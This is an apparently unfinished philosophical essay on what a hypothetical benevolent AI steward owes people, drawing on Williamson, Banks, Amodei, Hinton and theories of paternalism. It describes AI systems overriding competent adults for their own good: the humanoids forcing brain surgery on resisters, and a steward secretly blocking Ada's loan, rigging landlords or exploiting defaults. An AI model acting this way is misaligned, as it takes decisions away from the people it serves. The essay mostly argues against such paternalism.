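# What a Benevolent AI Steward Owes Humans: Meaning, Agency and Paternalism

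## The idea of an AI that looks after people

A benevolent AI steward is a hypothetical AI that is more capable than the people it serves, wishes them well, and has the power and the task of looking after their welfare. Writers have imagined one since at least the 1940s, and some of the people who build AI now discuss versions of it as a serious prospect. The steward is assumed to mean well and usually judge correctly, so the problem is to work out what it owes the people in its care, and what it should leave alone even when stepping in would make their lives go better by every available measure. Most public argument about advanced AI instead concerns machines that turn on people or obey the wrong ones.

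### Fiction and poetry

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, is an early version of this idea and still one of the harshest. Underhill, a small-town dealer in household robots, walks home one afternoon and finds a rival's showroom on what had been a vacant block. The new machines, called humanoids, wear name plates with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." One greets Underhill by name, offers him a free trial at home, and says that the humanoids have eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. It then says it is time to discuss winding up his business. That evening Underhill whistles as he mends the screen on the kitchen door, because he enjoys working with his hands.

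The humanoids win customers first and take control afterwards. They replace police officers and bank tellers, put Underhill out of business, and then forbid any activity that might hurt someone, which includes most of what people do. People who resist undergo brain surgery that leaves them happy. Sledge invented the humanoids after his own scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them, fails, and comes back from the operation content and with no memory of his past. Underhill ends the story sitting with folded hands because he has nothing left to do. The humanoids do what Sledge built them to do, and people surveyed after the surgery would report high satisfaction. Williamson said much later that the feeling of the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib too long and he could not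 hate the people who overprotected him, because he loved them.

Twenty years later, a similar arrangement could look like paradise. Brautigan's short poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (1967) describes a meadow and a forest where animals and computers live side by side, and then a world in which people are "free of our labors" and back among their fellow mammals. The machines watch over everyone, and nobody in the poem decides anything. Readers have never agreed on whether Brautigan meant it. The speaker's eager asides, such as "(it has to be!)", suit a sincere hope and a parody of one about equally well.

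The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks developed the fullest version in his books about a society called the Culture, published between 1987 and 2012. His 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* describes some thirty trillion people living mostly on ships and giant artificial habitats run by very powerful AIs called Minds. The Culture has no laws, and nothing is compulsory. Anyone may call a vote on any issue and every citizen has one vote, but a machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. A drone follows a murderer for life to prevent a second murder. People may leave for another civilisation if they give up the Culture's technology and accept some supervision on arrival. Starships do not need humans, whose status aboard is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

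Banks saw a drawback in this. People hate to feel exploited, he wrote, but they also hate to feel useless, and citizens of the Culture would find pure enjoyment slightly empty. They rely on the good works of Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, to feel useful vicariously. That work raises the steward's problem again on a larger scale. Banks told Conyers (2011), in *In conversation with David Conyers*, that the Culture interferes with less developed societies "for their own good, naturally", and answers anyone who doubts the wisdom of this with a mass of excellent statistics. In the same interview he described the Culture as a symbol rather than a blueprint. In a 2010 interview published by Roberts (2014), he described it as a place humanity might hope to reach after dealing with its stupidities.

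Critics have been less comfortable with the Minds. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, treats them as the governors of the worlds they run, whether or not those worlds hold referendums. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has objected that the Minds leave the human characters too little of importance to do.

### Amodei's essay and Hinton's mothers

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed from the poem's title for *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what the world might look like if AI went well. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His central forecast is that such systems could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to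 ten years. He hopes this would bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious disease, the end of most cancer, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth in poor countries, but is less confident about it because economies depend on human institutions that extra intelligence cannot simply speed up.

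These are forecasts of what people could achieve with AI, and Amodei never proposes that machines should govern. He wants everyone to be free to choose what to become, doubts that governments should hand their economic policy to an AI even if it could plan an economy, and does not suggest replacing judges. The hardest problem he raises is what he calls the opt-out problem. Some people will refuse the new technologies, and they may be the people whose decisions the technologies would most improve, so they would fall further and further behind. Amodei thinks this would be a moral blemish on the whole achievement. He still rejects coercion, and hopes that better public understanding of science and most people's tendency to adopt useful technology eventually will help.

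In places the essay comes closer to stewardship. Amodei sees promise in a personal AI coach that would study how someone deals with the world, teach them to do it more effectively, and keep nudging them towards their best self. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match the record of the planners behind East Asia's fast growth, and asks how governments might adopt them without losing self-determination. He also wonders how people would live once their labour no longer had a market value. He suggests, as a guess with many possible problems, an economy in which AI systems hand out resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in humans, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. Still, a machine that coached each person, ran the budget and decided what to reward would be close to a steward. Amodei is fairly relaxed about meaning,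 because people already enjoy plenty of things that others do better. A sequel of January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, turned to the risks.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, openly wants AI to be a caretaker. He proposed that technology companies give their models "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports a later talk in Toronto, where he argued that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He contrasts this with today's products, saying that people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

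Hinton compares caring AI to a mother because he is concerned with human survival. He expects machines to become much smarter than people, and he sees mothers and babies as a case where the less intelligent party controls the more intelligent one. He also thinks only caring AIs could protect humanity from rogue ones. The comparison has some appeal as a defence against extinction, but it is a poor model of good care for adults. A mother decides for a baby because the baby cannot yet decide, and she normally expects to stop as the child grows up.

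### What makes a steward

An AI steward is a system that is more capable than the people it serves, is benevolent, has power over their circumstances, and has the task of looking after their welfare. It is benevolent if one of its aims is people's good as an end in itself, whether or not it feels anything. It can have power over people without using force, for example by controlling credit, permits or the information they see.

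It is a large assumption that an AI steward would be benevolent. The philosophers Price and Vold describe two problems with morally superior machines. The "getting started" problem is how to specify good aims for a machine when people are confused and divided about their own ideals. The "destination" problem, to which stewardship belongs, is what life would be like if that worked. Price and Vold fear that people would give up part of their autonomy to guides so skilful that nobody would notice the limits, and would end up in "a well-curated moral zoo". They concede that losing a freedom can be progress, as it was with the freedom to keep slaves or to send children to work in factories. But those were freedoms to harm others. A steward may also try to stop people from harming only themselves, and the precedents for that are much weaker.

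Suppose Ada, a competent adult, wants to put her savings into a bakery, and the steward correctly estimates an 85% chance that it will fail within three years. Of every hundred people in her position who opened such a shop, about 85 would have to close it in that time. The money is hers, nobody else depends on it, and nobody has misled her.

If Ada works out her costs in a spreadsheet, she is using a tool that has no aims for her and only does the calculation. If she consults an adviser, the adviser may know more than she does and care how things turn out, but can only tell her the odds and leave the decision to her. A guardian has a duty to look after someone and can refuse to release the money. But courts appoint guardians for people who, unlike Ada, cannot manage their own decisions, such as children without parents or adults with advanced dementia. Most of the difficulty with the steward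 comes from its combining an adviser's knowledge, or far better, with a guardian's power over people who can run their own lives.

AI systems of late 2026 are still some way from this role. They come closest in capability. In January, Axios reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. They also fill parts of the role by advising people about health, money and relationships, and by carrying out tasks for them as agents. But developers cannot yet be sure what aims a system has learned, customers can switch products, and nobody has put an AI in charge of a population's welfare.

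### What would be good for Ada

Even with an 85% chance of failure, opening the bakery could be a good choice for Ada. Suppose that success would make her life better by *B* and failure would make it worse by *L*, both on whatever scale measures how well her life goes. The expected value of opening the bakery is then 0.15*B* − 0.85*L*, which is positive only if *B* is more than about 5.7 times *L*. A failed bakery might leave her poor and ashamed. She might also be glad to have spent three years on it, in which case *L* is small. The steward's forecast of closures includes neither *B* nor *L*, and to estimate them the steward needs a view about what makes a life go well.

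Philosophers usually sort such views into three kinds. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure, including contentment and joy, and little suffering. A hedonist steward would ask how Ada will feel working beside the ovens at four in the morning, and how she will feel if the shop closes. According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the facts. Ada wants the bakery, though she presumably also wants a secure old age. According to objective list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement. Building the shop herself could then make Ada's life better even if it made her tired and anxious.

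The three theories can diverge widely, as they do over Sledge after the operation. A hedonist has trouble explaining what Sledge has lost if his contentment is real and lasts. A desire theorist can point to everything he used to want, but has to explain why those old wishes should count against the new ones, which the humanoids satisfy. An objective list theorist can answer most directly that he has lost his knowledge and his life's work, but must then tell a man who is happy and wants nothing else that he is badly off. None of the theories settles who should decide.

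### Owing and merely doing good

If someone borrows a thousand dollars from a friend and gives it to a hospital instead of paying it back, the gift may do more good than repayment would, but the borrower still owes the friend the money. To owe a person something is to be subject to a claim that the person holds. The friend can insist on repayment or forgive the debt, and if the money never comes, the friend has a complaint that no stranger shares, however much good the gift did.

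The steward could likewise wrong Ada while benefiting her. Suppose it secretly arranges for every landlord in town to turn her down, and she keeps her savings and retires in comfort. Judged by results, it may have done well. But if it owed her the truth, or the chance to decide for herself, it still wronged her, and she would be entitled to an explanation even if she was grateful. Some people doubt that a machine can owe anyone anything. If it cannot, the people who build and deploy it have much the same duties.

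Philosophers who judge actions by their consequences raise a more serious objection. They see duties such as honesty and non-interference as useful rules for creatures who are often wrong about what will help others and often biased in their own favour. A steward with good forecasts and no selfish interest would need the rules less, and could break them when its forecasts clearly showed that doing so would help. The reply is that Ada's claim to decide about her own savings never depended on other people being bad at predicting whether a bakery will succeed. Improvements in the steward's judgement would weaken her claim if it rests on the fallibility of whoever would interfere, but not if it rests on the fact that the life is hers.

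The steward could also take away Ada's freedom, autonomy or agency, which are different losses. Freedom depends on the options that others leave open, so Ada loses some of it when the landlords turn her away, even though her judgement and skill are unaffected. (Some political philosophers would add that she is unfree even if the steward never uses its power, because she is still under its rule.) Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and judgements. If the steward had spent a year coaxing Ada into or out of a love of baking, her autonomy would have suffered even if every option remained open to her. Agency is the capacity to bring about outcomes through one's own choices and efforts. If the steward let Ada open the shop but then baked the bread, kept the accounts and sent in the customers, she would have chosen the bakery unhindered, but very little of what happened there would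 be her doing.

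## Paternalism: what it is and why it is thought wrong

Paternalism is interfering with a person, or deciding for them, without their consent and for their own good. Examples include a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor hiding a diagnosis to spare the patient distress. Most philosophers think paternalism towards competent adults needs a justification, but they disagree about why. Only some of their reasons would still apply to a steward that rarely makes mistakes.

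### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z, or by leaving Z undone, if:

1. this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. Y has not consented to it; and
3. X's only reason is a belief that it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

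Dworkin words the conditions so that people can agree that an act is paternalistic but disagree about whether it is wrong. The second condition requires only that the person has not consented. They need not have objected, so an interference they don't know about can still be paternalistic.

Suppose that Ada, the would-be baker, has enough savings for most of what she needs but wants a bank loan to buy the ovens. The steward still puts the chance that the shop will close within three years at 85%, and it could order the bank to turn her down. The order would meet all three conditions if the steward acted only for Ada's sake. It would not be paternalistic if the steward acted to protect the bank's depositors. If the steward had both aims, the word "only" would make it unclear whether the order met the third condition, as Dworkin recognises. The order would also restrain the bank, which needs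 no protection. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, meaning that the interference restricts more people than it protects. His example is a ban on making cigarettes.

The steward could instead leave the bank alone and refuse to help Ada write her business plan. In cases like this, it is harder to say what has been interfered with. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018) gives a sharper example. Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs, and her friend Rob hides his car keys so that she cannot take his car to one. Many people would call this paternalistic even though the keys are his. In Ada's case, much depends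 on who else could help. The refusal is an inconvenience if the town has a dozen accountants, but if the steward writes every business plan and the banks accept no others, it stops her as surely as an order to the bank would.

Third, the steward could change a default so that Ada's savings go into a retirement fund each month unless she sends one message to opt out. She can still spend the money as she likes, so she has lost no liberty, but she may have lost some autonomy. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits someone's autonomy if, on finding out about it, they would reject it and it would stop working on them. So the steward has interfered with Ada if she would be furious to discover the new default and reverse it at once, but hardly at all if she would shrug and leave it alone.

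The steward could also tell Ada the odds without being asked. Under Dworkin's definition this is not paternalism, because it removes no option and leaves the reasoning to her. The same is true of a health warning on a cigarette packet. Telling her could become paternalistic if the steward inflated the figure or repeated it every morning until she gave up. Saying nothing can also be paternalistic. If Ada had a right to know the odds and the steward hid them to spare her worry, its silence would meet all three of Dworkin's conditions.

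### Kinds of paternalism

Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice is uninformed or not really voluntary, while hard paternalists would sometimes override an informed and voluntary choice. The usual example is from the last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An official sees someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill thought the official may seize the walker, because the walker does not want to fall into the river. A soft paternalist would hold the walker only long enough to find out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe. If he knew and still wanted to cross, even to his death, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might not.

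Mill also wrote that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person taking the risk can judge whether the motive is good enough, so others should warn that person but not intervene to prevent the act. He made exceptions for children and for people too delirious or distracted to think. The rule applies directly to Ada, because an 85% chance of losing a shop is a serious danger but not a certainty.

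Another distinction is between paternalism about means and paternalism about ends. Someone who cares more about safety than convenience but never buckles a seatbelt is choosing poor means to their own end, and a paternalist about means would make them buckle it. A motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to a lower risk of death has made no such error, and only a paternalist about ends would force him to wear a helmet. If Ada wants a secure old age above all, and thinks a bakery is the best way to get one, the steward could say that blocking the loan corrects her means. If she wants to run a bakery even though it will probably fail, blocking the loan would overrule her ends. Paternalism about means can still be hard to justify, because people sometimes defeat their own aims knowingly and voluntarily.

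The American philosopher Joel Feinberg did more than anyone to develop the soft view, mainly in his book *Harm to Self*. He treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice becomes less voluntary if the person is coerced, has an important fact wrong, is too upset to think clearly, reasons badly or has hardly considered the matter. Few choices are free of all these defects, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he set a higher standard the larger and harder to reverse the possible harm. If Ada buys a thirty-dollar cake tin on a whim, her choice is voluntary enough. If she signs away her savings in the week of her mother's funeral, it probably isn't, though it probably would be if she had first spent two months with the accounts. A choice that could kill her would have to meet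 a still higher standard. The standard doesn't depend on whether the choice is wise, so a foolish choice can be fully voluntary.

Feinberg's rule would give a steward a sensible reason to slow people down before grave decisions. It also contains a loophole. Factual mistakes make a choice less voluntary, and beside a much better-informed system everyone is mistaken about almost everything. A steward that measured people against its own knowledge could find that no grave human choice was ever voluntary enough, and would then be a hard paternalist in all but name. Arneson notes the general danger that a high enough standard of voluntariness makes the soft position trivial. But if the steward can correct Ada's mistake by telling her about it, it should tell her. Once she has understood the odds and still wants to go ahead, her ignorance is no longer a reason to stop her. (How to test whether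 someone is capable of understanding and weighing such things is a separate matter.)

Arneson also doubts that voluntariness deserves so much weight. Someone may know they are impulsive and like being that way, so that even a reckless, barely considered choice is recognisably theirs. A person may also have a splendid life through good luck without ever deliberating much, or deliberate with great care and still suffer one disaster after another through bad luck.

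Feinberg meant his principle to limit the criminal law, and he was willing to let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. A steward that controlled credit, permits and information would rarely need the criminal law, so his principle, read strictly, would leave most of its power unrestricted. But his reason for the principle applies more widely. He wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", which seems to count against a blocked loan as well as a prison sentence. On his view, the present self also has authority over the future one. Young people who start smoking fully aware that older smokers tend to regret it still choose voluntarily, and so would Ada, even if the steward could show that at seventy she would wish she had kept the money.

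### Mill's case against interference

Mill, in *On Liberty*, held that adults of ordinary understanding should be free to do what affects only themselves, and to take the consequences. Others may offer them advice, and even press it on them, but they are the final judges. He gave several arguments for this, and some are much weaker than others when applied to a steward that really does know better.

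One premise is that people are the best judges of their own interests. Mill thought that nobody else cares nearly as much about a person's wellbeing as that person does, and that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider could. This premise fails when the outsider is the steward. It might use Ada's sleep, spending and history, and the records of thousands of bakers, to predict more accurately than she can how she will feel in the ninth month of starting work at four in the morning. We also assume that it cares about her.

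Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference with purely personal conduct was that the public is likely to interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". It applies general rules to people it does not know, and often mistakes what it dislikes for what is bad for them. Mill asks the reader to imagine a Muslim majority forbidding everyone to eat pork, and recalls how the Puritans suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they were strong enough.

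Mill's strongest argument against interference depends on how likely the interferer is to be wrong. Suppose an interference benefits someone by *g* if the interferer has judged correctly and harms them by *h* if not, and that the interferer judges correctly with probability *p*. On average the interference helps if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means *h*/*g* must be less than *p*/(1 − *p*). Mill thought a majority's opinion about other people's private conduct was as likely to be wrong as right. That makes *p* equal to 0.5, so interference helps on average only if a mistake does less harm than a correct judgment does good. If a steward is right 95% of the time, its interference helps on average unless the harm is at least 19 times the benefit. A good steward therefore answers this argument more completely than it answers Mill's others. People might still want a rule against interference,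 because from outside they could not easily tell a steward that is right from one that is merely confident. That is a good reason to be careful about giving a steward power, but it gives little guidance to one that already has power and knows its own record.

Mill's argument about the human faculties holds up better. He argued that perception, judgement and self-control, like muscles, improve only with use, and that people use them when they choose for themselves. He admitted that someone without these qualities might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing even the stunted people of his own day with them would be a considerable loss. This argument applies even when the guide is right,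 and a better guide may do more damage because people will rely on it more.

But Mill's argument about the faculties is a reason to let people practise choosing, not to leave every choice to them. A driving instructor lets the learner drive but has a second brake pedal. A steward could likewise leave people thousands of decisions to practise on and take over only the few that would ruin them. If Ada would learn just as much from running a market stall, this argument gives the steward no reason to let her risk her savings on a shop.

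Mill also valued what he called experiments in living, in which some people try unusual ways of life, others see how they turn out, and society slowly improves. He thought that very few of these experiments would improve on established practice, but that life without them would become "a stagnant pool". Good forecasts make some of them unnecessary, because the town need not watch Ada fail to learn that bakeries often do. But forecasts will be less reliable for ways of life that nobody has tried. A steward that stops every plan it expects to fail also stops collecting the evidence that could correct it. If the true failure rate for shops like Ada's had fallen to 60% and the steward had blocked them all, it would go on believing the rate was 85%. So this premise still partly holds, as long as the steward has something left to learn.

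Mill's argument from human variety is weaker. He observed that a man cannot get a coat or boots to fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is harder still. This is a reason not to force everyone into one pattern, but a steward that knew each person closely could tailor each life to the person living it.

One of Mill's remarks does not depend on anyone's knowledge. He wrote that a person with reasonable sense and experience should lay out his life in his own way, even if another way would be better in itself, "because it is his own mode". Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, a paper that predates his encyclopedia entry of the same title, finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one from good consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. The argument from consequences can create only a presumption against interference,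 which a steward with a long enough record of success could overcome. Arneson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Paternalism*, divides the wider debate in much the same way. Some opponents think that paternalism does more harm than good in practice, and others think that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results.

Mill was willing to compel children, but his reasoning does not let a steward compel adults on the ground that they are like children compared to it. He drew the line at maturity and ordinary understanding, which adults do not lose when a more intelligent being appears. He thought even a genius could claim only "freedom to point out the way". One of his reasons, that the power to compel others corrupts whoever holds it, does not apply if we assume the steward stays benevolent. His other reason, that compulsion is inconsistent with everyone else's freedom and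 development, still applies.

### Wronging someone while being right

Several philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with paternalism without assuming that the person who interferes is ignorant. The first were followers of Kant, who hold that overruling a competent adult, however mistaken, treats that person as a mere means to their own good. More recently, philosophers have proposed three accounts of exactly what makes paternalism wrong.

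Seana Shiffrin, an American philosopher of law, thinks paternalism consists in substituting one's own judgement for someone else's. By her definition, which Groll quotes in full, A behaves paternalistically towards B when A aims to affect B or B's sphere of legitimate agency, and puts A's judgement or agency in place of B's on B's own interests or other matters legitimately under B's control, because A regards its own judgement or agency as in some way superior. A need not be concerned for B's welfare. If the steward quietly changed Ada's bread recipe only for her customers' sake, because it knew a better one, Shiffrin's definition would still apply. Merely refusing to take part in something is different. If the steward would not draft Ada's contract with a supplier because it thought the terms exploited the supplier, it would be acting on its own scruples and leaving her judgement about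 her own affairs alone.

On this account, the wrong lies in taking over a matter that was Ada's, so a superior mind that does this wrongs her even if its judgement is correct. As Shiffrin acknowledges, she needs a separate theory of which matters are legitimately a person's own. A consequentialist could propose that every decision belongs to whoever would make it best, but that would suggest Ada loses the right to use her own kitchen when a better cook moves in next door. If she keeps that right, it is hard to see why she should lose the right to decide about her savings when the new neighbour is a better forecaster.

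The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. The paternalist acts on a negative judgement about someone's ability to run their own life, and so fails to treat them as a free and equal person. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) discusses one of Quong's examples, in which a friend asks to borrow money and you are sure he will spend it on something that makes him worse off, perhaps drugs. You are entitled to refuse, but if you refuse for his own good, you treat him as unfit to decide. The philosopher David Enoch replies that merely holding a true belief about your friend wrongs nobody. Acting on it may wrong him, because his authority over his own life is a reason not to refuse for the sake of his wellbeing. If Enoch is right, the friend's autonomy explains the wrong, and the insult adds little to that explanation.

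The insult account is even weaker against a steward. People resent being ranked below their equals, but a chess champion need not feel insulted because a computer sees further ahead. The steward would think the same of everyone, so its opinion of Ada would not rank her below her neighbours. It might do so if the steward let good planners open shops and stopped bad ones. Quong could reply that Ada is able to run her own life, and that a steward which takes over treats her as though she were not. That complaint is fair, but it seems closer to Shiffrin's point about whose decision it was than to a complaint about an insult. Groll, who once had some sympathy with the insult account, wrote in 2018 that its critics had more or less convinced him.

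Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, considers how one person's will should figure in another's reasoning by comparing two patients who need a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands the procedure and refuses it because he does not think it worth the risk. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is and believes in conspiracies involving his doctor, so someone else must decide for him. That person may properly do what Carl wants, perhaps because forcing surgery on a frightened man would hurt him more than it helped. Groll calls Carl's wish substantially decisive because it counts so heavily in judging what is good for him. He calls Bob's refusal structurally decisive because it settles the matter and means that what is good for Bob is no longer a question for the doctor to decide.

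Now suppose the doctor tells Bob that she has weighed everything up and decided that he should not have the operation, because he does not want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can still protest that the decision was not hers to make.

A well-meaning steward could easily behave like this doctor. It would put a value on Ada's having her own way, add that to the loan's other likely effects, and approve the loan because the total came out in her favour. Ada would get her bakery, but the steward would have treated her as if she were Carl, and it might refuse her next year if the total came out against her. More accurate sums would not help, because authority about what to do, as Groll argues, differs from authority about what is true. Evidence against an expert's claim gives people less reason to believe the expert, but a demand that Ada is entitled to make keeps its force even when granting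 it will do her no good.

This is the best explanation of how a superior mind could be right about Ada and still wrong her, but it needs a reason why her will has this standing. In 2012 Groll tied that standing to sound judgement, which Ada has if it means ordinary good sense, but which nobody has if the steward's forecasts set the standard. By 2018 he was defending a right of competent adults to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for the sake of their own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. Friends and partners normally have this authorisation without asking, which is why gifts and surprise parties are not wrong. A steward would have no such relationship with people, and its whole job is to look after their good, so nearly everything it did might violate this right until they had agreed to it.

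Van Oosterum objects that views like Groll's exclude too much from consideration. In a case adapted from Arneson, Tom is competent and not mentally ill, but he is so upset by a disappointment, such as losing out on a job, that he wants to kill himself, although he knows he will probably change his mind. Nearly everyone would stop him. If his will removed his wellbeing from consideration, no amount of wellbeing could justify stopping him. Van Oosterum concludes that autonomy and wellbeing are reasons of the same kind, which have to be weighed against each other. Groll can reply that rights are not always absolute, and that Tom's is overridden. On either view, a steward may sometimes interfere with a competent adult when the stakes are as high as a life, but Ada is risking her savings.

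### The case for paternalism

The mildest defence of paternalism comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2003 for "libertarian paternalism". Its tool is the nudge, which they define as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, a canteen can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol staff in a pension automatically but let them opt out, which raises saving. Their best argument is that whoever designs a choice can't avoid influencing people. The food has to go somewhere and the pension form has to have some default, so the designer may as well pick the arrangement that helps people reach their own goals. A steward that ran a society's systems would set a great many defaults, and could hardly leave them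 all to chance.

The main objection is that many nudges exploit the weaknesses they are supposed to make up for. Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stay with the existing arrangement. It rewards their inertia, and they end up with a sensible pension that they did not choose for reasons of their own. Often they do not notice the nudge, which is part of why critics call some nudges manipulative. Telling people about a nudge can help, and it need not make the nudge less effective. In a 2014 study of choices about end-of-life care, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a default worked just as well after the researchers had told people about it.

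The freedom to opt out would also be worth less against a steward. A canteen manager knows roughly where people tend to look, but a steward that knew Ada well could find the one arrangement she would almost never resist. She would still be free to choose otherwise, but she would rarely do so. In *Positive Alignment*, a paper whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing actively. They warn that such systems could become paternalistic if they hid their values, pushed users towards a narrow set of goals and called the result benevolent. They propose letting users decide what a system should aim at, so that one person can choose an AI that holds them to their long-term plans and another can choose one that simply follows instructions.

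Sarah Conly thinks nudges are often too weak. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that people are irrational so often that their choices regularly defeat their own goals. When that happens, she argues, a government serves those goals better by preventing people from acting on their decisions, and she would accept a ban on cigarettes. The argument has real force, since a smoker who dearly wants to see her grandchildren grow up gains very little from being free to buy another packet. It would suit a steward even better than a government, because a steward could deal with each person's actual mistakes without needing one law for everybody.

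However, Conly's argument depends on knowing what people's goals are and how much each one matters to them. A smoker may be failing to pursue a long life, or may want a long life less than a researcher assumes. Most people have several goals and no fixed way of weighing them against each other. Suppose Ada wants both a bakery and a comfortable old age. The steward can prove to her that the bakery endangers her comfort in old age, but this doesn't show that choosing the bakery would be irrational. If she looks at the figures and still prefers the bakery, Conly's argument gives the steward no ground for stopping her, because it applies only when people choose poor means to their goals.

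Arneson also defends paternalism that overrides people's ends, not only their choice of means. Suppose some young people like to walk in the woods during hunting season without bright clothing, for the thrill of it. They know the danger, they carry insurance, and the hunters would feel no guilt about an accident. Arneson would still make them wear red, because preventing harm to the walkers is enough to justify the rule. He thinks it is fanatical to treat a right against paternalism as absolute, since a trivial interference can protect an enormous good. He adds that people differ widely in how well they choose, largely because of genes and upbringing they did not pick. A rule that protects everyone's choices equally may therefore benefit most those who already choose well, which is a difficulty for defenders of Ada's freedom, since they tend to picture someone sensible.

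Jason Hanna defends the broadest version of the view. He holds that people may intervene in someone's affairs whenever doing so serves that person's best interest and wrongs nobody else. He rejects the objections that paternalists misjudge when to interfere, insult the people they interfere with, and impose their own values on them. It does seem strange that a benefit to Ada could be a reason for almost anything except interfering with Ada, when even the soft paternalist on the bridge seizes a stranger for the stranger's own good. The view also would not lead most people to meddle constantly, because people usually dislike being stopped, running one's own life is usually part of living well, and outsiders usually know too little to do better.

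But the last of these limits would not apply to a steward, and the other two are only quantities in its calculation. Under Hanna's principle, a human official with poor information should show considerable restraint. A steward could estimate how much Ada would resent a refusal, how long the resentment would last and how much she would gain from making her own mistake, so under the same principle it should step in whenever it estimates that doing so would leave her better off overall. Even if it were right every time, it would still be announcing a decision that was not its to make, as Bob's doctor did.

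## Consent, capacity and what people would want if they knew more

Bob's doctor should not have weighed up the operation for him, because Bob could decide for himself and had already refused. Yet people act on each other's behalf all the time, and often rightly. A surgeon operates on an unconscious stranger, and a daughter with power of attorney sells her father's house. People usually justify such acts by saying that the other person consents now, consented earlier, cannot decide, or would consent if they knew more. A steward could appeal to any of these reasons, but the last would let it do almost anything.

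### Four grounds for acting for someone else

If Ada asks the steward to manage her savings, it is not being paternalistic when it manages them. Medicine has the most developed rules about what makes consent valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry, many health professionals use a checklist of four items: the patient must be able to decide, must receive the relevant information, must understand it and must choose voluntarily. A steward would find some of these hard to satisfy. It knows far more than it could tell Ada, so it has to choose what to tell her, and that choice might determine her answer. If no bank will deal with her unless the steward manages her money, her agreement is hardly voluntary. Even valid consent to manage her savings doesn't let the steward control her diet, and she can withdraw it.

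People can also consent in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A Ulysses contract works in the same way. For example, a person with bipolar disorder might ask doctors, during a stable period, to treat the next manic episode even if the person protests at the time. An advance directive is less troubling because it usually takes effect only once the person can no longer decide. *Eating and drinking interventions for people at risk of lacking decision-making capacity* explains that doctors in England and Wales must follow a valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment even if the patient may die as a result.

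A Ulysses contract is harder to justify because the person it binds may be protesting when it is enforced. Ulysses' crew could ignore his begging because they knew the Sirens' song was causing it. But suppose that at thirty Ada forbids the steward ever to release her savings for a business, and at forty she wants the money for a bakery. Nothing has distorted her judgement. She has changed her mind. A steward should therefore enforce such a contract only if it names the condition that Ada expects to distort her judgement, and only while she is in that condition. The steward should not ask people to sign open-ended contracts that it could use against their later wishes.

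An unconscious patient cannot consent, so someone else must decide for them and needs a basis for choosing. Under English law, that person must act in the patient's best interests, which depend partly on the patient's own outlook. *Seeking Certainty?*, a study of rulings about minimally conscious patients, lists what the decision-maker must consider, including the patient's past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their choice.

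That last item is a form of hypothetical consent. Here it guides a decision that someone else has to make anyway. But a steward could also use it to replace a decision that a capable person has already made. It could block Ada's loan and tell her that she would have agreed if she had known what it knows. The steward would nearly always know something she did not, so her refusals would count only when it agreed with them. It therefore matters a great deal who counts as capable.

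### Testing whether someone can decide

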